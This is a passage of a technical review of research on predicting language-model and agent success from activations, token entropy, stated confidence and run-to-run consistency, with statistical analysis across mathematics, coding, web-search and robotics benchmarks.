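Disagreement among a model's answers to rewordings of a question can reveal that a correct answer is unreliable. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered a HARP question about complex numbers that six of the other seven models missed. On seven rewordings, it chose the right option twice and the same wrong option three times, and it gave no usable answer twice.

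The other problem is to find (x + 2)² given that √(x + 2) = 2. All seven other models solved it. Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option on the original wording, then the right one on all seven rewordings. The disagreement rate was zero, which correctly indicates an easy problem but doesn't help identify the wrong answer. Any signal calculated from other attempts at a problem has this weakness, which matters most on extreme-success tasks, where the other attempts nearly always succeed.

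### Predicting success before the answer begins

A model's activations at the end of a question already contain information about its difficulty. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* trained a linear probe on MATH to predict answer entropy from these activations. The predicted entropy for new problems rose with labelled difficulty and was higher still for AIME. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict success directly. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered without random sampling, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.79 across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, compared with 0.68 for a predictor based only on the words in the question.

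Probes did better still on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at least for weak models. The probes predicted whether any of five attempts would succeed. Their AUROC was 0.91 and 0.90 for two small coding models that solved about 15% of the problems, and around 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved almost 80%. For the two small models, predictors that used the question's words instead of the activations did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84.

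GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could repeat the mathematics test with progressively longer solutions. In the table, the success rates and AUROCs are for a majority vote over five answers on the three mathematics benchmarks. The correlations are between predicted and measured pass rates on E2H-AMC.

| Reasoning | Success rate | Linear probe, AUROC | Question's words, AUROC | Linear probe, correlation | Question's words, correlation |
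|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes information about success harder to extract from the activations. A small neural network trained on the same activations had an AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, which suggests to them that the information is still there but in a form a linear probe can't use. On E2H-AMC, however, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe, and its correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

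The predictor based on the question's words doesn't use activations, yet its performance fell by a similar proportion. This suggests a simpler explanation, that success became harder to predict from the question by any method. We would expect this as the model starts to solve nearly everything, because more problems have pass rates close to 1 and five attempts are too few to rank those problems reliably.

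Some of the drop in AUROC could also be noise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and at the high setting the majority vote got two wrong. With so few failures, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard deviation of 0.21, and this benchmark counts for a third of the average. The correlations on E2H-AMC are more reliable because its test set has 2,975 problems.

The activations predict how hard students find a problem much better than they predict the model's own pass rate. Their correlation with the student-based ratings was at least 0.83 for every model and reasoning level. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ratings draw on many students while GPT-OSS-20B's pass rates come from five attempts per problem. For the Qwen2.5-Math models, with 50 attempts per problem, the correlation with the pass rate was 0.64. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer solutions to problems that students find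 hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A monitor that used length to predict failure would therefore flag many correct solutions.

### Predictors that ignore the attempt

A probe applied while the model is answering, unlike one applied beforehand, could distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Researchers have reported AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95 for such probes. Bulut's baselines have AUROCs in the same range, though they use only the results of other attempts at the same problem. They scored 0.873 on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, and 0.917 on 64 GPQA questions with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B. For 92% of the DeepSeek-R1 problems, the baseline had only one other attempt to use.

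It may seem surprising that a single other attempt is enough. With two attempts per problem, the score is either 0 or 1, and

AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

where a is the chance that the other attempt succeeded if this one did, and b is the chance that it succeeded if this one failed. An AUROC of 0.873 means that a − b is about 0.75. This difference also equals the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between problems. For pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would be 0.33 and the AUROC would be only 0.67. If half the problems had a pass rate of 0.95 and half 0.05, it would be 0.81. DeepSeek-R1's pass rates on these problems must therefore lie mostly near the two ends. The calculation is approximate because some problems had more than two attempts.

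Bulut then tested a probe like the one Joey David described in 2025, which had a reported AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. On eight solutions per problem, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, close to David's result. Scoring each of these solutions by the pass rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave 0.981, so the probe fell well short of a good difficulty baseline.

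Bulut then compared solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures (5,632 solutions in total). The probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) when each problem was weighted by its number of failures, and 0.515 when weighted by success–failure pairs. Both are indistinguishable from chance. The result was similar at all ten points that Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

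The pooled AUROC also dropped, to 0.59 after 16 tokens, and stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 from 32 tokens on. Bulut attributes this to the activations, which still reflect the question at the very start of a solution but do so less as the model writes. The signal from token certainty doesn't fade in the same way, since Zhou and colleagues could still rank questions by its average over the first 1,000 tokens.

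These results affect how to interpret studies with a single solution per problem. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarised how uncertainty changes over a solution using its average in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A classifier using these features predicted success on GSM8K with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a system could use such early predictions to abandon bad solutions. But they generated one solution per problem, without random sampling, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise hard problems. Restarting would help only if the new attempt were more likely to succeed than the old one, and a measure of difficulty can't show that.

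Bulut also ran a smaller test with rules fixed in advance. The baseline used only information available before a solution begins: the problem's difficulty label and topic, simple features of its text, and which of two small models was attempting it. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on 33 held-out solutions. Adding 15 measurements, including entropy, from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, and the interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The test is too small to exclude a useful gain, so the comparison within the 22 problems is much stronger evidence.

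### When failures are rare

After finding no signal on average, Bulut checked whether the average was hiding one. A separate probe trained on each of the 22 problems could distinguish failures clearly after four tokens on only three of them:

| Failures in 256 attempts | Pass rate | AUROC, probe trained on the same problem | AUROC, probe trained on other problems | Median length of failures and successes, in characters |
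|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 93% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 2,364 and 15,321 |
| 49 | 81% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1,299 and 5,168 |
| 17 | 93% | 0.78 | 0.33 | Similar |

On the first two problems, failed solutions were much shorter than successful ones because the model had skipped its usual reasoning and gone straight to an answer. This was detectable in the activations after four tokens. A probe trained on other problems also worked, so skipped reasoning seems to look similar across problems. On the third problem, failed solutions were of normal length, and that probe tended to rate them as more likely to succeed than the successful ones. The 0.78 for the third problem's own probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of the 22 problems still reached an AUROC of up to 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the success labels.

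The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affect an average weighted by failures. Two problems with 216 and 223 failures, which the model solved 16% and 13% of the time, respectively, showed no signal.

This gives the outcome version of the claim some support for extreme-success tasks and none for extreme-failure tasks. A plausible reason is that when a model's normal approach nearly always solves a problem, a failure often means that the model did something unusual, which can show up in a signal. When the model mostly fails a problem, its normal approach leads to the wrong answer, so a failed attempt looks like most other attempts. The rare successes could stand out, but they didn't in Bulut's data.

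The evidence is thin because it comes from a later check on three problems, one of which had a pass rate of only 81%. The 22 problems also represent the easy end poorly. They contain 94% of all failures, which leaves roughly 140 for the other 106 problems, or about 1.3 failures per problem in 256 attempts. Most of the extreme-success tasks had too few failures to analyse, so the test didn't cover them.

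Bulut's test was also limited to a small distilled model and mathematics problems. Bulut recomputed the activations with a compressed copy of the model, whose top choice of token matched the original text 91% of the time. The probes stopped at 512 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues found most of their information about individual attempts near the end of a response. Larger reasoning models may skip their reasoning less often, which would remove the clearest warning sign.

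Token entropy showed a similar pattern on a larger set of problems. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each MATH-500 problem. On 88% of the 463 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the wrong solutions had higher average token entropy than the right ones. The mean increase was 112% and the median 84%. When Ding and colleagues grouped the problems by how many of the 20 solutions were correct, they found that wrong solutions had higher entropy on problems the model solved more often.

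This fits the idea that rare failures are easier to detect, since unusually high entropy makes an error more noticeable. But the grouped comparison covers only wrong solutions. Measuring how well entropy separates right from wrong solutions at each pass rate would also require the entropy of the right solutions in the same groups. The 88% compares averages over all tokens in the right and wrong solutions to a problem, so it isn't an AUROC, and one long, incoherent solution can raise the average for all the wrong ones. The pooled AUROC for single solutions was 0.746, which again includes differences between problems.

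The model may also matter. Zhou and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of only 0.53 for token entropy, averaged over five other models on harder questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to random sampling, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rises from 48% to 67% when the sampling temperature drops from 1 to 0.25. Many of its errors at the higher temperature must therefore be slips caused by an unlucky choice of token. Such slips could raise the entropy of the tokens that follow, so a model that makes fewer of them might show a smaller difference.

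### Why one threshold can fail

*ARES* found that wrong solutions contain more high-entropy tokens than correct ones on easy problems, and fewer on hard problems. Its training method runs a model eight times on each problem and treats the problem as easy if six or more attempts succeed and hard if two or fewer do. A token counts as high-entropy if its entropy is in the top 5% for the batch and it is on a list of words that often mark a step in reasoning, such as "but", "however" and "therefore".

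Suppose that solutions contain the following numbers of these tokens. The figures are invented to keep the example simple.

| Problem | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 20 |
| Hard | 60 | 40 |

A rule that accepts solutions with fewer than 15 high-entropy tokens works perfectly on the easy problem but rejects every solution to the hard one, including the correct ones. Raising the threshold to 50 gives worse results, because the rule then accepts both correct and incorrect solutions to the easy problem and only the incorrect ones to the hard problem. Accurate predictions need a separate rule for each problem, accepting solutions below 15 on the easy one and above 50 on the hard one.

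Pooled AUROC would hide the failure on the hard problem. If the model solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, and attempts both equally often, then 90% of all correct solutions are to the easy problem. Each correct solution to the easy problem has fewer high-entropy tokens than any wrong solution, so the signal's pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though its AUROC on the hard problem alone is 0.

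Differences in difficulty between problems in the same group could explain the result for easy problems. A problem with eight successes contributes only correct solutions, while one with six also contributes two wrong ones. If slightly harder problems lead to more high-entropy tokens, wrong solutions will contain more of them on average even if attempts at the same problem don't differ. This kind of mixing is an unlikely explanation for the reversal on hard problems. Problems with no successes contribute only wrong solutions, and if they are the hardest ones, those solutions should contain more high-entropy tokens, but *ARES* found fewer.

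Solution length is a more likely explanation for the reversal. *ARES* counts high-entropy tokens without dividing by the length of the solution, and correct solutions to hard problems were longer than wrong ones. A longer solution will contain more high-entropy tokens even if the model is no less certain about each token. Ding and colleagues averaged entropy over tokens and found that wrong solutions had higher entropy on the great majority of problems. The reversal may therefore be more about how long a model keeps exploring a hard problem than about how uncertain it is at each step. A monitor based on average token entropy might avoid the reversal, but one based on length or a raw count of uncertain tokens would not.

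## Coding and multi-step agent tasks

Tests check how a program behaves, but token probabilities describe its text. A model can therefore write every line with high confidence and still get the logic wrong. In longer tasks, an agent may take dozens of actions and change its approach several times, so it also matters at what point in an attempt an uncertainty signal starts to predict success.

### Predicting whether a program will pass

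Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared 17 signals computed from the programs a model writes, including token entropy, disagreement between up to ten sampled programs, and a judge model's ratings. They tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+ (164 short functions) and MBPP+ (378 introductory problems). Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the best signal had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no signal was best in all eight.

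Picking the best of 17 signals inflates these results. On HumanEval+, an uninformative signal has an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 17 independent ones would reach about 0.59 by chance. The real signals overlap, so chance would contribute somewhat less. Six other signals, taken from the prompt before the model wrote any code, did nearly as well. Their highest AUROC was 0.70, and most were between 0.52 and 0.62.

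One of Rathnasuriya and Yang's examples shows why token probabilities miss errors. CodeLlama wrote two programs for a task that requires comparing every pair of elements in a list. One program did this and passed, while the other compared only neighbouring elements and failed. The two programs had similar average token confidence because both are ordinary, well-formed code.

The comparison leaves out BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder tasks that rely on software libraries. Rathnasuriya and Yang say some models passed so few of these tasks that the AUROCs would be unstable. The table uses their pass rates to test this explanation, assuming one program per task. "Rarer outcome" is the number of passes or failures, whichever is smaller, and "noise" is the standard deviation of AUROC for an uninformative signal.

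| Model | HumanEval+ pass rate | Rarer outcome | Noise | BigCodeBench pass rate | Rarer outcome | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1% | 56 | 0.048 | 6.5% | 74 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 49 | 0.049 | 20.6% | 235 | 0.021 |
| OpenCoder | 78.0% | 36 | 0.055 | 23.8% | 271 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 47 | 0.050 | 8.2% | 93 | 0.031 |

With BigCodeBench excluded, the published AUROC range of 0.598 to 0.696 covers only benchmarks with pass rates between 34% and 78%. The exclusion doesn't show that signals are impossible to test on tasks that models mostly fail, because BigCodeBench is so much larger than HumanEval+ that its AUROCs would have been more precise, even for CodeLlama. Thoria and colleagues also dropped a benchmark that a model mostly failed, so more than one study underrepresents difficult tasks.

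Results from repeated attempts help show how many of a benchmark's tasks are of intermediate difficulty, which the pass rate alone does not show. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue et al., 2026) drew 100 programs per task from eight models and reported both the pass rate of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of five attempts passes. GPT-4.1-mini scored 58.3% and 64.5% on these measures across 200 MBPP tasks. If every task had a pass rate of 58.3%, the second figure would be 98.7%, so the model must nearly always or nearly never solve most of the tasks.

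For Mistral 7B on QuixBugs, a set of small programs to repair, the same figures were 40.0% and 71.5%. Allowing five attempts instead of one can raise the chance of success on a single task by at most 53 percentage points, so an average rise of 31.6 points means that the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on at least 59% of the tasks. Coding benchmarks can therefore differ greatly in how many of these intermediate tasks they contain, even when the models tested have similar scores.

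Ren and colleagues measured uncertainty by running the 100 programs sampled for each task on up to 20 inputs and comparing their behavior. Two programs that return the same values count as similar even if their code looks different. The measure is an entropy that is 0 if all the programs behave identically and 1 if they all behave differently. On several benchmarks, it separated tasks with at least one correct program from tasks with none, with an AUROC above 0.85.

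This supports the sorting version at the difficult end, but the test counts a task solved once in 100 attempts the same as one solved every time, so it doesn't show where intermediate tasks fall. Entropy also stays low when nearly all the programs have the same bug, as it does with repeated errors on knowledge questions. Because the measure has one value per task, it can't help identify which programs fail.

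### Confidence before and during an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each BigCodeBench task before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Probes on the activations of small coding models found much stronger evidence that failure can be predicted before any code is written. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

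Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models could act on these estimates. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. On average, the model could solve half the tasks, and it saw the results of the contracts it accepted. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable contracts and a share f of the others, its expected profit per contract offered is (h − f)/2. Accepting every contract gives an expected profit of zero, because h and f are both 1. Accepting 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others gives an expected profit of $0.20 per contract offered.

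GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so Sonnet's confidence must have contained useful information about the tasks from the start, but the model profited from it only after becoming more selective.

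Barkan and colleagues found that agents' confidence did not reliably become more accurate as they worked on a task and learned more about it. They tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that an agent solves by reading and editing code. Each agent could use up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their solution than after the first step. Models with a reasoning mode did no better than the others.

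The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The experiments also compare attempts at different tasks, so a single AUROC reflects both how well an agent detects a bad attempt and how well its confidence tracks the difficulty of the task. The first could improve while the second got worse.

### Training confidence on final outcomes

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguishes between these possibilities. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a saltshaker in a cabinet. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Each step then counted as a success or a failure depending on how the attempt ended.

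A step's position alone can predict whether its attempt succeeds when failed attempts run longer. If a successful attempt takes 10 steps and a failed one takes 50, ranking steps only by how early they come gives an AUROC of 0.90, because most steps of the failed attempt come later than any step of the successful one. In ALFWorld, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's confidence. Hathidara therefore measures pooled, between-task and within-task AUROC over steps instead of whole attempts. For the between-task version, every step gets the average confidence for its task. A fourth measure, depth-matched within-task AUROC, compares only steps at the same position in different attempts at the same task, so neither task difficulty nor step position can raise the score.

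Comparing only the first three steps also removes the effect of position. Within those steps, ranking by step number does no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

The training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt a task several times and reinforces behaviour that earns more reward than the group's average. Hathidara ran six attempts per task and added a confidence reward equal to 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise. An agent that states 0.8 earns 0.96 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the probability of success given everything the agent has seen so far. Four versions of the training differed in how they weighted successes and how they encouraged the agent to state a wider spread of confidence values.

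| AUROC | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Pooled AUROC improved significantly in all four versions. Between-task AUROC also rose in all four, but significantly in only one. When Hathidara compared the same tasks before and after training, within-task AUROC over the first three steps fell slightly in every version, by amounts that chance could explain. These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, but their 95% intervals exclude a gain of more than about 0.06.

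The clearest change came at the first step, before the agent had received any response to its actions. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. Before training, the agent, run without random sampling, had stated a confidence of exactly 50% at this step on all 64 tasks tested. Training therefore taught the agent to recognise from the task description which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at the same task were likely to fail.

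This result is unsurprising given the reward. Early in a task that the agent solves half the time, nothing may yet distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. The agent then earns the most reward by reporting a confidence of 0.5 on every attempt, which gives a within-task AUROC of 0.5. Even an agent trained perfectly on final outcomes could be unable to tell which of its attempts will succeed until something happens that affects the outcome.

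The mix of tasks also favoured learning about difficulty, because the untrained agent had both successes and failures on only 20 of the 128 test tasks. On the other 108, it either always succeeded or always failed, so knowing the task was enough to predict every outcome in the data.

Most of the apparent improvement in calibration, which is far larger than the improvement in AUROC, comes from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belong to successful attempts. The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but stating 5.7% confidence at every step would already score 0.054. Over the first three steps, where 20% belong to successful attempts, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.161 for always stating that percentage.

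Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts, with larger gains. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, pooled AUROC rose from 0.462 to 0.850. But each task had only one recording, so these figures only compare attempts at different tasks. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.799.

TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games, is a partial exception to the main result. On tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training there, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. But the evidence for a usable signal is weak. Across all tasks with mixed outcomes, within-task AUROC for the first three steps averaged 0.476 before training and 0.506 after, both near chance. A control agent rewarded only for reporting confidence in the right format reached 0.517, so Hathidara does not attribute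 the gain to the reward for accurate confidence.

When the agent worked live in WebShop, it succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after. Only two or three tasks had both successes and failures, too few to measure within-task AUROC. Here again, evidence about individual attempts is scarcest for tasks with extreme failure rates.

### When an agent changes course

Early confidence can also fail because the agent may later abandon the approach it was assessing. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters attempted each of 646 questions eight times and output a confidence estimate at every step.

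Stated confidence at the last step of an attempt predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Combining the signals, or averaging them over the steps so far, made little difference.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early results to the agent changing its approach partway through. In one example, the agent has to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally combines the clues. Its confidence falls from 70% to 55% over these four searches, then rises to 95% once it has found and checked the right person. The low values reflect searches that the agent is about to abandon, so they don't reliably predict how the attempt will end.

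Li and colleagues counted such changes by searching the agents' text for phrases like "let me try a different approach". The method misses about a quarter of the changes that a human reader finds but almost never reports a false one. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of attempts contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5.

They then checked whether difficulty could explain the pattern, using GLM-4.7's attempts at BrowseComp questions. They grouped the questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded and measured how well confidence predicted the outcome one step before the last change of course and five steps after it. The final column, which is not from the study, gives the highest AUROC that could be reached by a score that stays the same across all attempts at a question, calculated from the accuracy in each group. It is a range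 because the exact mix of success counts isn't known.

| Successes in eight attempts | Accuracy | Average changes of course | AUROC before the last change | AUROC after it | Highest AUROC from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 (hard) | 4.8% | 10.6 | 0.490 | 0.742 | 0.82–0.92 |
| 3–5 (medium) | 50.3% | 7.1 | 0.539 | 0.821 | 0.50–0.63 |
| 6–8 (easy) | 90.9% | 3.2 | 0.567 | 0.766 | 0.65–0.85 |

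After the last change of course, confidence predicts success best on medium tasks, which is the opposite of what the outcome version predicts. This result is also the hardest to explain by difficulty, because the medium questions all have similar success rates. A score based only on the question could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.63. Confidence reached 0.821, so it must contain information about individual attempts. The limit is approximate because the AUROCs include only attempts with a detected change of course. Differences between questions could produce the AUROCs for hard and easy questions.

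The result on medium tasks is probably strong because the agent can often tell whether it has succeeded. The answer to a question with several clues is hard to find, but the agent can check any candidate against each clue. On a medium task, some attempts find a page that fits and others don't, and the agent's final confidence reflects the difference. A model solving a mathematics problem usually has no comparable check, which may be why signals based on certainty did so poorly in mathematics.

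Scoring errors could also lower the AUROC on the hardest and easiest tasks. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was right. If the judge were wrong on 2% of attempts and confidence had a true AUROC of 0.90 in every group, the measured AUROC would be 0.74 on hard tasks, 0.88 on medium tasks and 0.82 on easy tasks. Only 4.8% of attempts on hard tasks were scored as successes, and about 40% of those would really be failures that the judge had accepted. On easy tasks, about a fifth of the recorded failures would be correct answers. The judge's actual error rate may be lower, but this simple model puts the three groups in the same order as the real results.

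The ranking of the groups is uncertain because it comes from one model on one benchmark, without confidence intervals, and the hard group contains few successes. The evidence that confidence can distinguish attempts at medium tasks is stronger, because 0.821 is far above the limit for difficulty alone.

It is less clear that the change of course itself makes confidence more accurate. Confidence becomes more accurate near the end of an attempt anyway, and five steps after the last change is later in the attempt than one step before it. An observer also can't tell during an attempt whether a given change will be the last.

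The weak results before the last change are also relevant to the sorting version. GLM-4.7's success rate was 4.8% on the hard questions and 90.9% on the easy ones, so any signal that tracked difficulty would have a high pooled AUROC. Its confidence halfway through a BrowseComp attempt had an AUROC of only 0.56, which means that early confidence barely separated the easy questions from the hard ones.

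The wording of the confidence question may partly explain why confidence predicts success poorly in the middle of an attempt. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find relevant information, and a search can do that even when the agent has no chance of answering the question correctly. Li and colleagues also tested one of the Qwen3.5 models with two other methods, both of which asked for the probability that the current approach would lead to the right answer. Confidence was still a weak predictor in the middle of an attempt and a strong one at the end, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

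Coding agents gave better early signals. Li and colleagues ran three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer:

| AUROC of stated confidence | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the way | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |
| 50% | 0.717 | 0.781 | 0.655 |
| 70% | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| End | 0.789 | 0.866 | 0.851 |

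These agents changed course less often, an average of 2.1 times per attempt compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands have lasting effects. An agent can ignore a failed web search, but it has to repair the files it has altered or keep working with them, so an early problem is more likely to affect the result.

This is plausible, but the AUROCs combine attempts at different tasks, so the early signal may reflect only how hard each task is. The Qwen3.5-122B results fit this explanation, since the AUROC is already 0.76 after a fifth of the attempt and hardly changes from then until the end.

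### Agreement between repeated runs

An agent that takes the same actions every time may be more reliable than one that behaves differently on each run. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency by running each of three models ten times on every task in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. For each situation that two or more runs reached, it calculated the share of pairs of those runs that took the same action. For example, at the start of one household task, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop. Twenty of the 45 pairs agree, so the score there is 0.44. The task's score is the average over all the situations, with more weight given to those that more runs reached.

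Agreement rose with the success rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.83 in ALFWorld, 0.57 to 0.74 in AppWorld and 0.25 to 0.40 in WebShop. In ALFWorld and AppWorld, the rise was steepest at high success rates. Agreement is therefore better at identifying tasks that an agent nearly always solves than at separating tasks the agent sometimes solves from tasks it never solves. This is only half of what the sorting version predicts.

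Agreement predicts success least well on WebShop, because some tasks that the agent never solved had high agreement. Ma and colleagues suggest that shopping follows a fixed routine of searching, choosing a product, selecting options and buying, so an agent can go through the same steps every time and still buy the wrong product.

To calculate AUROC, Ma and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least five of its ten runs succeeded. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. With this cut-off, chance strongly affects how intermediate tasks are labelled. A task with a true success rate of 50%, for example, would count as a success 62% of the time. Even a perfect measure of difficulty would be poor at separating the intermediate tasks counted as successes from those counted as failures, so a high AUROC has to come mainly from tasks with success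 rates closer to 0% or 100%.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared easy, medium and hard tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Each model attempted each question ten times, using tools to find and read documents. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones.

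Much of this gap comes from differences in difficulty. Mehta classed a question as easy if the average accuracy of all four models on it was at least 80%, medium if it was 40% to 79%, and hard if it was below 40%. The table gives accuracy on consistent questions minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

| Questions | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132) | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
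| Medium (32) | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Hard, with more lenient scoring | +8.9 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +11.5 |

On hard questions, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they were consistent than when they were inconsistent. This was partly due to the scoring, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. It rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta instead accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference, all four models were more accurate when they were consistent. The three original reversals were small, and each group contained only 9 to 24 questions, so they could have been due to chance.

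A model that consistently repeats its actions on a hard question is more likely to be right than one that doesn't, but it is probably still wrong. In 61 cases, a model was consistent on a hard question, and the original scoring marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. Mehta estimates that about 30% of those 52 answers were actually correct, which leaves roughly 36 errors, or 60% of the consistent cases.

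On medium questions, all four models were more accurate when they were consistent, and for three of them the gap was wider than on easy questions. Accuracy on easy questions is already high, which leaves little room for a gap. Claude's was above 90% whether or not it was consistent. The wider gap on medium questions therefore doesn't show that consistency is more informative there. The largest gap, 34.3 points for Gemini, compares only 9 consistent questions with 21 inconsistent ones.

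The groups also reflect difficulty across four models combined, so a medium question may be very easy or very hard for each individual model. Within the medium group, consistency may therefore be separating very easy tasks from very hard ones. Grouping the questions separately for each model, based on its own ten runs, would avoid this.

Stated confidence predicted success much less well in this study than in ALFWorld or AppWorld. For the three models that Mehta compared on the same 100 questions, its AUROC was 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency. Agreement about actions early in a run also barely predicted whether the majority answer would be right, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60 at the second step.

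### What repeated robot trials add

With robots, researchers can separate the effects of the task, the starting position and chance. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It attempted ten simulated household tasks, each from 50 starting positions, three times per position. The researchers' uncertainty score measures how much the starting scene differs from those in the model's training demonstrations. They compared this score with disagreement between two separately trained models.

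At first, the model had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those and almost always failed the other seven. One version of the new score correlated at 0.94 with the tasks' success rates, but the number of demonstrations of each task correlated at 0.997. The score showed which tasks the model had learned, which is useful if nobody has kept a record of the demonstrations but doesn't help much in predicting whether an individual attempt will succeed.

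Keller and colleagues then trained the model on more randomly chosen demonstrations over ten rounds. Its success rate rose from 24% to about 50%, and many more tasks had a mix of successes and failures. The correlation between the score and the tasks' success rates fell to about 0.70. Sorting tasks by difficulty had been easiest when the model almost always succeeded or almost always failed at nearly all of them, as the sorting version predicts.

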